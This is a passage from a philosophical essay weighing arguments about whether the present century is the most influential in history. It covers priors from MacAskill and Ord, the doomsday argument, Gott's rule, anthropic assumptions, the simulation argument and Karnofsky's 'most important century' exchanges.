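He then argues that we should count people instead of centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so the coming century is more like a twentieth of human history than a two-thousandth. This raises the prior to about 5%, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys version. Fairly modest evidence could raise either figure above 10%.

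MacAskill has several objections. If the first person ever born used Laplace's rule to judge whether they were the strongest person who would ever live, they would answer 50%, even if they knew that billions would follow. The result also depends on whether one starts counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the Industrial Revolution. And the probabilities fail to add up. If there will be exactly three people, Laplace's rule gives

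1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

as the total chance that one of them is the most influential, though one of them must be.

Ord replies that he would not use the rule for strength or beauty. He would use it only if the future population were radically unknown or the event could happen only once. The starting date also matters less when we count people, because early populations were small. He thinks MacAskill's method is too strong, because it almost rules out extinction or lock-in within the next century before anyone has looked at the risks.

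Much of the disagreement comes from applying the priors to different claims. Somebody must be the most influential person ever, but a lock-in may never happen, and the missing quarter in MacAskill's example is the chance that it doesn't. The date of technological maturity resembles Ord's case, because a civilization can first reach maturity only once. Whether people alive now can influence the outcome more than anyone else is closer to MacAskill's case.

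Ord's prior has a different weakness, which he acknowledges. Laplace's rule gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event, so it predicted the past badly. The problem is much smaller for the version he prefers, which uses the Jeffreys prior and divides history into 20 equal groups of people. That version gave about a 1 in 8 chance of getting this far without the event.

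Another commenter proposed averaging over several simple patterns, in which influence rises, falls, peaks or stays level over time. After accounting for the fact that earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse, the commenter estimated about a 2% chance that the most decisive moment will come in the next ten centuries. That is 0.2% per century, well below Ord's 5% and far above one in a million trillion.

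### How much credence is left?

Greg Lewis, who debated the argument with MacAskill online, complained that the later version never states a final credence. Readers could easily think MacAskill's credence was one in a million or less. Snodin, in *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, also regrets the missing numbers. A footnote to the 2019 post does give a range of 0.1% to 1% for the claim that this is the most influential time, though MacAskill calls these figures "very made-up and very unstable".

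To get from a prior of 1 in 100 million to 0.1%, MacAskill must accept evidence with a Bayes factor of about 100,000, all of it from informal considerations such as fast growth and humanity living on only one planet. Going from 0.1% to 10% takes a further factor of only about 110. If informal considerations can justify the first update, it is hard to see why arguments about AI could never justify the second.

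Snodin points out that the astronomical prior also has little bearing on the choice between spending and saving. Nobody can reliably pass money on for more than about 1,000 years, so we need to compare our time only with the next ten centuries. If donors should spend their money during some 20-year period within that time, the chance that we are living in it is

20 / 1,000 = 1 in 50,

before looking at any evidence. That justifies some doubt, but ordinary evidence could overcome it.

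MacAskill has since largely changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted reasoning from broad trends and base rates, as he had done, with reasoning from how a particular process works. He had informally compared the two for several years and thought the second had led to better predictions about COVID-19, solar power and AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become far stronger. He sees the next five to ten years as special partly because AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. He admitted that expert forecasters mostly did not share his new views.

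### Years, people or inventions

A public exchange in 2024 raised the same problem in a simpler form. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, argued that we should assume our time is ordinary, much as astronomers assume that the Earth has no special place in the universe. He supposed that humanity would last 300,000 years in all and that a lucky person lives for 100. He asked why anyone would expect the most important period to fall within that ".33%" of history. The correct figure is

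100 / 300,000 = 0.033%,

so the mistake made his own case look ten times weaker than it was.

Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, corrected the decimal point, but his more serious objection was that dividing one span of years by another assumes decisive events are equally likely in every century, including those before farming. Drawing loosely on Ord, he distinguished events by what they are spread evenly over.

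| Events spread evenly over | Example | Share falling within one modern lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The largest asteroid strike in human history | 0.03% |
| People | The birth of the greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technological and economic change | The most important invention so far | About 15% |

The 7% is the share of all humans so far who are alive now. The 15% comes from a logarithmic measure of productivity, in which every doubling counts equally. Alexander read it off a chart, and a similar calculation with world output gave him 20%. The 20% looks too high. Output has tripled in deBoer's lifetime, which would be a fifth of all logarithmic growth only if output had grown 243-fold (3⁵) in total. Population alone has grown more than a thousandfold since before farming. If output has grown a millionfold, deBoer's lifetime contains about 8% of the logarithmic growth, which is still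 more than 200 times his corrected figure.

Alexander then estimated the chance of a technological revolution as large as the agricultural or industrial one. Two of these have happened, so he doubled the 15% and got a prior of about 30% for another within a lifetime. This assumes that technology will keep changing about as fast as it has recently. Technological maturity would also be a much bigger change than either revolution, so the 30% does not apply directly to the radical view.

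In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer replied that people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s could have used the same reasoning to conclude that they lived in extraordinary times. They could have, but many of them would have been right, because industry was transforming the world around them. He also argued that progress has slowed since about 1970. Daily life in the United States changed far more between 1910 and 1960, when most homes gained plumbing, electricity and refrigerators, than in the next 50 years. This is a good reason to doubt that technology will keep changing faster and faster. It also counts against his calculation, because if the greatest improvements came within a single century, they were not spread evenly over 300,000 years.

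Alexander could not extend his method to the end of the world. If humanity died out tomorrow, about 7% of everyone who had ever lived would have been alive to see it, so being in the last generation would not be an absurd coincidence. But this does not establish how likely extinction is, since trillions more people might live first. He suspected that the doomsday argument, which is based on how early a person is born among all the people who will ever live, could be used to calculate that probability, but he was not sure how.

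## Does being born so early count against a vast future?

On both the radical and conservative views, the roughly 100 billion people born so far are a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live. Some philosophers think it would be very unlikely for us to be born this early, so they doubt that the later people will ever exist. If they are right, our place in history is evidence for the skeptical view.

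### The doomsday argument

Carter, the physicist who argued from timing that intelligence is rare, discovered this reasoning but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie later defended it at length in *The End of the World* (1996).

Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* (1999) introduces the argument with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, one person is created in each of 100 numbered cubicles. If it lands tails, only cubicles 1 to 10 get a person. You find yourself in cubicle 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, which MacAskill used to set his prior on influence, your chance of being there was 1 in 100 after heads and 1 in 10 after tails. That makes tails ten times as likely as heads, so your credence in tails should be 10/11, or about 91%.

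Now replace the cubicles with birth ranks, meaning people's positions in the order of birth. Suppose that either 200 billion people or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that both totals seem equally likely at first. Your birth rank is about 100 billion. The chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large, so

odds for the smaller total = (1 / 1) × (200 trillion / 200 billion) = 1,000 to 1.

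Your credence in the smaller total rises from 50% to 99.9%. If it started at only 5%, it would still rise to 98%. Bostrom uses a birth rank of 60 billion, but any rank below 200 billion gives the same factor. The factor grows with the larger total, reaching five trillion if that total is a trillion trillion, as in MacAskill's example of a partly settled galaxy.

The argument favours a small total number of people ever born, but humanity could still survive for a long time. If the population fell to a million and stayed there, and people lived to 80, the next 100 billion births would take eight million years. The argument also does not make it pointless to reduce the risk of extinction, because lowering the prior probability of extinction also lowers the final probability.

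More strangely, the doomsday argument seems to imply that people's plans affect events they cannot control. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, imagines a gambler who will spend her winnings on space colonies. If she wins, many more people will live, and she will have been born surprisingly early among all people. The argument therefore implies that she should expect to lose, even though the dice are fair. Northcott (2016), in *A dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, describes another awkward case, in which the argument either requires a belief in miracles or is irrelevant. Such cases suggest that the argument is wrong somewhere, but they don't show which step to reject. Bostrom, in *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle by Nick Bostrom*, calls it inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason."

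### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion independently, without comparing particular totals. If you observe something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that you are somewhere in the middle 95% of it. Its future will then last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. More generally,

P(future ≥ *Y* × past) = 1 / (1 + *Y*).

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), Gott applied this to our species, which he took to be 200,000 years old. The rule gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. He also concluded that we are unlikely to colonize the galaxy.

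Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, uses trams to explain the reasoning about colonization. A traveller who boards tram number 100 in an unfamiliar town should think there is a 50% chance that the town has at least 200 trams. Likewise, we live on the first planet where people have been born, so there is a 50% chance that people will ever be born on a second. By the same formula, the chance of people being born on at least *N* planets is 1/*N*, or one in a billion for a billion planets.

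The rule's forecasts depend heavily on whether one counts years or births. Applied to years, the rule gives humanity a 67% chance of lasting another 100,000 years, long enough for the extreme conservative view. But at today's population, about ten trillion people would be born in that time. Gott estimated that 70 billion people had been born so far, and from that figure the rule gives only a 0.7% chance of ten trillion more births.

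Gott tested the rule on 44 plays running in New York in 1993. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. Of the 312 predictions about world leaders that had been settled, 295 (94.6%) were also right. These results are less impressive than they look, because the upper limit of each prediction is 1,521 times the lower one.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes a harder test of Gott's rule. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department, six of them more than ten years old. The rule gave each dog a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six older dogs that it would die before reaching twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six had died without doubling their ages.

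Caves argues that the mistake is to apply a fact about a whole group to a member whose age you know. In a group of dogs of all ages, roughly half are in the first half of their lives. Once you know that a particular dog is 14, the forecast depends on how long dogs live. Gott's rule then gives the right answer only if the prior for a total lifetime *T* is proportional to 1/*T*², which suits things with no typical lifespan. Olum found that Broadway shows roughly follow this pattern after their first few months, which helps explain Gott's success with plays. The rule does badly for new shows. It gives a play that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but only 78% of such plays did.

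Gott replies that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that the rule should work for a dog picked at random. He also admits that data on lifespans give better forecasts where they exist, but we have none for other intelligent species. That is fair, but we know things about humanity that matter more than its age. Olum points out that the danger comes from our ability to destroy ourselves, and that it hardly matters how many millennia passed before we gained it. He expects humanity either to perish fairly soon or to colonize the galaxy and last a very long time. A smooth curve based on past age leaves out that split, which is most of what the three views disagree about.

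### Does existing at all favour a larger total?

The most common reply to the doomsday argument is that a larger total gives you more chances to exist. Under the self-indication assumption, which the philosopher Dennis Dieks was the first to discuss in this context, your existence favours each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in it. The two rules then cancel exactly:

| | 200 billion people | 200 trillion people |
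|---|---|---|
| Prior credence | 50% | 50% |
| After the self-indication assumption (1 to 1,000) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| After learning your birth rank (1,000 to 1) | 50% | 50% |

Olum defends the assumption by comparing two experiments. In both, a researcher with a large pool of volunteers tosses a coin to decide whether to put ten or 1,000 of them in numbered rooms. In the first, she picks them all at random. She is 100 times as likely to pick you if she needs 1,000, so if you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, the two group sizes are equally likely. In the second, she has promised you a place, so being picked is no evidence of the group's size, and a room number of ten or less makes the small group 99% likely. The doomsday argument treats your existence like the promised place. Olum thinks the random draw is the better comparison, because nothing guaranteed that you in particular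 would exist.

Opponents can answer that no pool of possible people was waiting to be selected. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds several arguments for the self-indication assumption flawed or inconclusive. The same disagreement appears in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the other waking. Each time she wakes, she must judge the chance that the coin landed heads. Self-sampling leads to one half and self-indication to one third, as *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) notes, and neither betting nor long-run frequencies clearly settle which is right.

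The self-indication assumption leads to absurd confidence about physics. In a case Bostrom invented, physicists have two remaining theories of the universe. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. A cheap experiment could decide between them. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells the physicists not to run it, because under the assumption the second theory is already a trillion times as likely.

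Olum mostly accepts this conclusion, but suggests that theories requiring more observers may deserve lower priors. Otherwise a crank could win any argument by claiming that every planet has an enormous number of invisible copies. Such a penalty would solve the physicists' problem, but if it also applied to humanity's future, it would revive the doomsday argument.

Rejecting the assumption creates problems too. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that the doomsday argument is presumptuous in the opposite direction, since it produces near-certainty about distant times that nobody has observed. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that every rival view must accept the doomsday argument. Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) offers a version of the doomsday argument meant to hold under either assumption. It puts the risk of global catastrophe at 0.2% a year,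 or about 18% over a century.

The self-indication assumption can also lead back to the skeptical view. In 2010 the researcher Katja Grace applied it to the Great Filter. Suppose that in some region of space either one civilization reaches our stage and then expands, or a million reach it and none expands. If we are that one civilization and have not yet expanded, the sky looks empty in both cases. But the second case contains a million times as many people in our position, so the assumption favours it by a million to one. Anyone who uses the assumption to escape the doomsday argument therefore has a new reason to expect that something will stop us from expanding.

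### Doomsday rings twice

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, agrees that the doomsday argument fails but defends a similar argument based on people's importance instead of their birth rank. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, good or bad, that any action available to them would make to the value of history. People living in a time of perils are extremely important in this sense if they can change the risk of extinction, even if they never try.

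Suppose 10 billion people live through the time of perils, and nobody before or after them is as important. These people are a tenth of everyone who ever lives if the total is 100 billion, but one in 10,000 if it is 100 trillion. Under self-sampling, finding that you are important therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. A 5% credence that humanity will end early becomes 98%, just as in the original argument.

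Mogensen thinks the self-indication assumption does not cancel this shift too, because your knowledge of where and when you exist has already offset its effect. Exactly one person occupies your place and time whether humanity's future is short or long. By self-sampling, knowing that you are that person favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which cancels the boost that self-indication gave to the larger one. Learning your birth rank then adds nothing, because your location already implies that you come before everyone who exists only if the future is long. Your location does not imply that you are important, so in Mogensen's view your importance is new evidence that self-indication no longer offsets.

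The last step seems to be a mistake. If you know that you are among the first 100 billion people, your chance of being one of the 10 billion important ones is 10%, whether or not trillions more follow, so the Bayes factor is 1. Mogensen gets a factor of 1,000 by comparing the important people with everyone who will ever live, including later people, even though you already know you aren't one of them. He can't ignore that knowledge, because his own reply to the doomsday argument depends on it.

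Being born so early may still be a reason to doubt that we have great influence. MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption and agrees that it neutralizes the doomsday argument, but he still wants strong evidence before believing that we are among the most influential people ever. To resolve the puzzle, Mogensen leans towards thinking that we have much less power over the long-run future than we suppose, and he compares us to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid fall. Someone who agrees can still believe in a vast future and give up only the belief that people today can do much to shape it.

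Mogensen also considers whether our importance might be ordinary because the danger never passes, but a risk that stayed high would almost certainly prevent a vast future.

### Who counts as one of us?

Self-sampling also requires a reference class, and changing it can change the answer. Olum imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees have the kind of mind that puts them in your reference class, you should be 99% sure the coin landed heads, and if they don't, only 50% sure.

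The same problem arises for a future galaxy full of digital minds or AI systems. Bostrom's primer lists this as a possible loophole. If our successors fall outside our reference class, the doomsday argument implies only that few more humans will exist, which is compatible with the radical view.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) give a reason to doubt this loophole in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They multiply the probability that somebody with exactly your memories exists by the probability that you are that person out of all *N* observers. Your memories include roughly when you were born, so only one position in the human sequence could be yours. Adding later people does not raise the first probability, and the second, 1/*N*, still produces the doomsday shift. They argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is at least as large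 as the group you are asking about. To ask how many minds will ever live in the galaxy, you would have to include digital minds in the class.

The mathematician Radford Neal had earlier proposed a rule that uses only the first of the two chances, which removes the shift. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) questions whether Neal's rule also answers Gott's version. Brewer and colleagues reject the rule because, much like the presumptuous philosopher, it strongly favours universes full of life.

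They describe the factor of 1/*N* as relatively modest, but its size depends on the totals being compared. For 200 billion people and a trillion trillion, it is five trillion, as before. They also accept that their method misleads some people. Someone who knew only that they were born in Monaco, and not how large any country was, would conclude that Monaco probably had more people than the United States. Brewer and colleagues reply that any sound statistical method misleads those who happen to get unusual data. If humanity does fill the galaxy, the method misleads everyone alive today in the same way.

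### The simulation argument

All these arguments depend on the premise that we really are early. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom considers the possibility that we only seem to be early. He assumes a computer running the right program could be conscious. A technologically mature civilization could then simulate its ancestors in enough detail for them to have experiences like ours.

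Simulating the mind of everyone who has ever lived would take little computing time. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, and Bostrom estimates that a brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations a second. Simulating their whole mental history would therefore take about 10³⁷ operations. A planet-sized computer of a kind engineers have already sketched could do 10⁴² operations a second, so it would finish in about a hundred-thousandth of a second.

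Let *f* be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that reach maturity, and *N* the average number of such simulations that a mature civilization runs. If each simulation contains as many people as the original history, then

share of people like us who live in simulations = *fN* / (*fN* + 1).

If only 1% of civilizations reach maturity, but each of those runs a million simulations of people like us on average, then 99.99% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilization reaches maturity, mature civilizations run almost no such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. He thought it sensible to give the three roughly equal credence.

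The first possibility would make the skeptical view nearly certain. The second requires almost every mature civilization to refrain, and a single enthusiastic exception could greatly raise the average. The third would explain why we seem to live so early, because most people who seem to live before a galactic expansion would be part of a historical model. It also avoids the problem with the chimpanzees, because it compares us only with people whose experiences resemble ours.

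The third possibility is little help to anyone who finds the radical view too strange. If we are simulated, the stars might be only a display, the distant past might never have happened, and whoever runs the computer could switch it off. The original strangeness also remains, because somewhere a civilization really did reach maturity, and some unsimulated people lived just before it did.

One objection to Bostrom's argument is that if we live in a simulation, what we know about computers may not apply outside it. But if we don't, our physics is real and the estimates of computing power hold, so assuming we are not simulated still leads to his three possibilities.

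Some people hold that we should act as if we were early even if we probably aren't. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated copies of you for every original. An action would help ten people in any case, and if you are the original it would also help a trillion later people. The chance that you are the original is 1 in 1,001, so the expected number of later people helped is about a billion, far more than the ten helped in any case.

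In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), Brian Tomasik objects that a bigger future could also contain more simulations of our period. Suppose the future has room for 10²⁴ lives, and a millionth of them are spent in such simulations, with ten billion people in each. That makes 10⁸ simulations, so the chance of being in the original is about 1 in 10⁸. The expected number of later people at stake is then 10²⁴ / 10⁸ = 10¹⁶, only a million times the ten billion alive now. Doubling the size of the future would also double the number of simulations and leave this ratio unchanged. Acting as if we were early still makes sense if simulations of our period use a tiny share of the future's resources and influencing the distant future is not a million times harder than helping people today.

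### How far credence can move

Suppose someone starts with a 50% credence that 200 trillion people will live. Self-sampling alone reduces that credence to 0.1%, but adding self-indication restores it to 50%. If the person finds both positions equally plausible, averaging the two results gives about 25%. Making the future larger hardly matters, because even a factor of five trillion cannot reduce the average below 25%. To get below 1%, the person would need to be about 98% sure that self-sampling is right and self-indication is wrong. Nobody has good grounds for that much confidence, because specialists have disagreed about this for decades.

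Averaging is a debatable method, since philosophers have no agreed way to divide credence among rules of reasoning. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that no rule for guessing which observer you are is rationally compelling, so nobody should use such guesses to draw conclusions about what the world contains. On that view, the doomsday argument would not change the 50% at all. Grace's argument could lower the figure even for someone who accepts self-indication, but the size of the drop depends on how likely it was that many civilizations would reach our stage.

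None of this helps us choose between the radical and conservative views. A delay of 100,000 years would add about ten trillion people to a future of a trillion trillion, an increase of one part in 100 billion. Our birth rank is therefore almost equally surprising on both views, so any credence the skeptical view gains comes from the other two in proportion to what each had before.

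## Does the argument that every view is extraordinary succeed?

Arguments about our early place in history made Karnofsky distrust his own conclusions for years. His answer to them is that nobody can escape by choosing a more sober view, because there isn't one. He never sets this answer out in steps, but they seem to be these:

1. The radical, conservative and skeptical views are all extraordinary.
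2. Being extraordinary therefore doesn't count against one view more than another.
3. The radical view therefore has no special burden of proof.

Karnofsky's conclusion is weaker than the argument's last step. In the comments on his essay, he asks only that people who hold the conservative view not impose an "inordinate burden of proof" before adopting his.

### Can every view be improbable?

Karnofsky suggests that people who find a claim too wild usually have some simple comparison in mind that makes it look unlikely. A founder may expect their startup to become the next Google, but there are perhaps millions of startups, and hardly any do. The comparison gives a low prior, so the founder has to show what makes this startup different.

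If "extraordinary" means having a low prior, the three views cannot all be extraordinary. The outcomes they describe cover every possibility, so their priors add up to 1, and at least one view must have a prior of a third or higher.

The premise makes more sense if the views share an improbable fact. Suppose someone wins a lottery at odds of ten million to one and can't remember which of three shops sold the ticket. The win was equally unlikely whichever shop sold it, so it gives no reason to favor one shop over the others. In Karnofsky's argument, the shared fact is that we were born before nearly everyone else. But we can ignore a shared fact when comparing the views only if it is equally improbable under each of them, and a view can also require other improbable facts.

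The researcher Ben Garfinkel made a similar point in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. He described a future in which, starting within thirty years, self-replicating robots leave Earth at close to the speed of light, enclose the galaxy's stars and use the energy to run octillions of digital minds. He found this much wilder than the same events starting a few hundred years from now, or than humanity simply dying out within a million years. If strangeness matters at all, a future ten times as strange as another might need more evidence, even if both are very strange.

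### Garfinkel's three probabilities

Garfinkel also doubted that the strangeness of the alternatives was relevant. He took the essay to be a reply to MacAskill's charge that the hinge of history hypothesis is fishy, and he traced that charge to three probabilities:

- *e*, the chance that a person makes a mistake when thinking about their place in history
- *h*, the chance that a person who makes no mistake believes they live at the hinge
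- *b*, the chance that a person who does make a mistake believes it

If someone believes they live at the hinge, the chance that they have made no mistake is

(1 − *e*)*h* ÷ [(1 − *e*)*h* + *eb*].

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of people make a mistake and that 5% of those people conclude that they live at the hinge. If *h* is 1 in 100 million, the higher of MacAskill's two priors, someone who believes they live at the hinge has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of being right. If *h* is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 15%.

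Strange alternatives don't obviously change any of the three numbers. It would be strange if interstellar travel were impossible and ours were the only solar system ever to contain life, but this would not make people better at judging their place in history. Garfinkel rejected the objection that *b* must be low because people have no more reason to be drawn to the hinge hypothesis than to other strange beliefs about the future. Garfinkel argued that a hinge within one's own lifetime is psychologically very different from one 100,000 to 200,000 years away. That seems right, because only the nearer hinge makes the believer important.

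The distinction between temporally and structurally extraordinary views comes from the same exchange. Garfinkel pointed out that quantum mechanics makes the world structurally strange but hardly makes someone's claim to live at the hinge more believable. Karnofsky replied that he had meant the temporal kind. This reply weakens part of his case against the skeptical view, because hidden aliens and brains that no computer can copy are only structurally strange.

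### Is the improbable part being early?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered that the strangeness of the conservative view does matter, because it changes where a suspicious person should look for the mistake. He compared three possibilities:

- We do not live at an unusual time, and the argument that we do is mistaken.
- We live at an unusual time but not at the hinge, and the argument for a hinge is mistaken.
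- We live at the hinge.

Someone who accepts that we live at an unusual time but denies that it is the hinge must believe in both an enormous coincidence and a mistaken argument. Denying that the time is unusual requires only the mistake, while accepting the hinge requires only a coincidence, which Christiano thought was not much bigger than the first. He concluded that suspicious people should question whether the stars are real and whether humanity can reach them, rather than criticize forecasts about AI.

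His conclusion depends on how much bigger the second coincidence is. Let *g* be the chance that the hinge falls in our time, given that we live in the period before an expansion. Let *f* be the chance that the arguments for a hinge would look this good even if it fell at some other time. The odds that we live at the hinge, and not merely in the unusual period, are then

*g* : (1 − *g*) × *f*.

The table takes *f* to be 5%.

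| Chance that the hinge falls in our time (*g*) | Odds that we live at the hinge |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 2 to 1 in favour |
| 1 in 100 | About 5 to 1 against |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 50 to 1 against |

Another commenter noticed that Christiano's reply resembled an earlier argument by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Shlegeris thought that nearly all of the improbability comes from our being early. Someone who did not know when they lived could easily believe that a civilization's early period is its most decisive, because a single disaster can wipe out a small population on one planet, whereas settlements far enough apart cannot destroy one another. If about a tenth of everyone born so far is alive today, living at the hinge is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people.

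On this argument, anyone who refuses to believe something so improbable should doubt that the future is vast, or suspect that we live in a simulation, before doubting that early people have influence. Shlegeris added that the same refusal would undermine MacAskill's advice to invest, because a fund that grew for a very long time would also give its early founders far more influence than almost anyone else.

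The factor of ten matches the top row of the table, but it compares us only with people already born. On the extreme conservative view, people alive today are fewer than one in a thousand of those who live before the expansion. The bottom row then applies, unless we have another reason to single out our time. So Christiano's reply is most convincing to someone who already expects the early period to end soon, which is what the radical view has to establish.

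Maxwell Tabarrok denies that being early is improbable. In *The most important century is not unlikely*, he borrows the example of an infinite hotel from the physicist David Deutsch. Every guest has a finite number of rooms below their own and infinitely many above, so every guest is very close to the beginning. If progress never ends, people in every century will similarly be near its start. That would remove the coincidence, but it would not help the radical view much, because a position shared by every century would not be a reason to think ours decisive.

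### From one in ten million to one in a thousand

After Christiano's reply, Garfinkel reconstructed the argument in two steps. Before looking at any evidence, we should think it unlikely that we live even within 10,000 years of the most consequential century in history. But there are strong reasons to think we might, so a reasonable person should give this a credence of at least 20%. If the decisive century does fall within the next 10,000 years, there is roughly a 1 in 100 chance that it is ours. The result is

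0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002,

or 0.2%. Karnofsky said that this sounded right to him.

Karnofsky makes a similar calculation. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, the prior probability that this century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, it drops below 1 in 10 million.

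He then uses the fact that we are early. Suppose humanity will launch a galaxy-wide civilization at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, or has a 10% chance of launching one in the next 100 centuries. Either way, a given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for the launch. The first version's estimate is a little high because it treats the launch as certain. Karnofsky thinks expansion is more likely than not to never happen, which would reduce the figure to less than 1 in 2,000.

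He puts the probability that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15 to 30%. He admits that a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 is still about 100 times too low, "so there's still a burden of proof". The table shows how much evidence each starting point requires.

| Starting credence | Bayes factor needed to reach 15% | Bayes factor needed to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (every century equally likely) | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |
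| 1 in 1,000 (Karnofsky) | 180 | 430 |
| 1 in 500 (Garfinkel) | 90 | 210 |

So the argument reduces the burden of proof about ten-thousandfold, but a prior of 1 in 1,000 still requires strong evidence. The box of coins described earlier had the same prior, and even a detector that never missed a gold coin would have raised the probability only to 9%.

Neither starting figure is strictly a prior, because both already include evidence about space travel and humanity's age. Garfinkel accepted that one could call his 20% fishy too, but he thought the evidence for it was robust enough to overcome a low prior. His result falls within the 0.1% to 1% range that MacAskill gave in 2019. The two sides therefore nearly agree once they have counted the general evidence, but they disagree about how much the specific evidence about AI should add.

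Karnofsky thinks some of the remaining burden disappears because this is plainly not an average century. In *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century*, Spencer Becker-Kahn objects that listing ways in which a century is special does not make a particular event more likely to happen in it. Karnofsky would have to show, for example, that transformative AI is likely given unusually fast economic growth, and Becker-Kahn complains that he never does. Becker-Kahn adds that deep uncertainty about when AI will arrive allows for late dates as well as early ones.

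The criticism is fair, but the missing step is not hard to supply. A century with far more research than any before it is more likely to contain any given discovery. One report that Karnofsky cites applies this idea to AI. It estimates the chance that a person would give to artificial general intelligence if they knew only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. The best guess was a 20% chance of success by 2100, within a range of 5 to 35%. Because the field is so young, the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made. It therefore takes fairly little further evidence to believe that such AI will arrive this century, but more to believe that it would soon lead to a galaxy-scale civilization.

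Karnofsky does not seem content to rely on the general argument alone. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentions the idea that even a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century might justify much of the same work, but says he is not sure it would.

He also worries about setting the burden of proof too high. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. But a burden set too low would mislead people in ordinary centuries, which are far more common.

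A commenter called ofer thought that how people should act mattered more than what they should believe. Suppose Alice believes she has been elected president of a country so populous that many of its citizens wrongly believe they are president. She is probably deluded too, but the citizens would want anyone in her situation to do the job, because they need the real president to do it and the deluded ones make no difference. The comparison fits the hinge of history less well, because people who mistakenly prepare for a hinge use up money and effort that later generations could have used.

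### Different kinds of strangeness

In his reply to Garfinkel, Karnofsky conceded that the conservative view is, in a certain sense, significantly less wild than his own, and that a reasonable person could prefer it for that reason. He also accepts in *Most important century*, the summary page of his series, that longer time frames would put us in a "less wild position". The second step of the argument therefore fails as a comparison between the radical and conservative views. Both place us near the start of an expansion, but the radical view also singles out this century or the next few, and that claim needs its own evidence.

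Becker-Kahn objects to Karnofsky's remark that the two views are the same "in the scheme of things". He argues that if the conclusion is about this century, it must matter in which of the next 1,000 centuries the technology arrives. But Karnofsky is defending two claims, which the essay makes easy to confuse. The comparison of the three views supports the claim that we live in a special era. The summary page uses the speed of economic growth to support the further claim that we live in a special century.

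The skeptical view is a bigger problem for the argument because Karnofsky judges it by a different standard. He calls the other two views extraordinary because of what they imply about our time, but the skeptical view mainly because near-certainty about it would take too much confidence. Garfinkel suspected that "wild", when applied to a level of confidence, was mostly another word for irrational. Near-certainty about any of the three outcomes would be irrational, so all three views are extraordinary in that sense. But this objection doesn't apply to anyone who gives the skeptical view a credence of 60 or 70%.

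Our time can also be much less extraordinary on the skeptical view than on the others. If humanity dies out soon, being among the first 100 billion people is not unusual. Karnofsky falls back on the claim that we live during the fastest growth there will ever be, but this changes little, because at least 7% of everyone who ever lived would have lived through that growth too.

Whether this difference should favour the skeptical view depends on whether the doomsday argument is sound, which is still disputed. Karnofsky's argument is therefore most effective against someone who accepts that humanity will eventually expand but dismisses the radical view as too strange, because that person already believes we are among the earliest people who will ever live.

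### Crazyism

One reader compared Karnofsky's essay to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's idea of crazyism. His blog post *Crazyism* calls a position crazy if it strongly conflicts with common sense and the evidence does not decisively support it. Crazyism about a topic is the view that at least one of the topic's basic truths is crazy in this sense. Quantum mechanics may be an example, if every workable interpretation conflicts with common sense and none is clearly better supported than the rest.

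In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, Schwitzgebel (2014) separates the claim that some view contrary to common sense must be true from the claim that the evidence does not compel us to believe that view, whichever it is. He has since used Karnofsky's word "wild" for the same combination. According to Readly's review of his work, *Philosophy in the wild* (2024), he calls a theory wild if it is both bizarre and dubious. One of his examples is materialism, the view that everything is made of physical stuff. He argues that if it is true, the United States is probably conscious.

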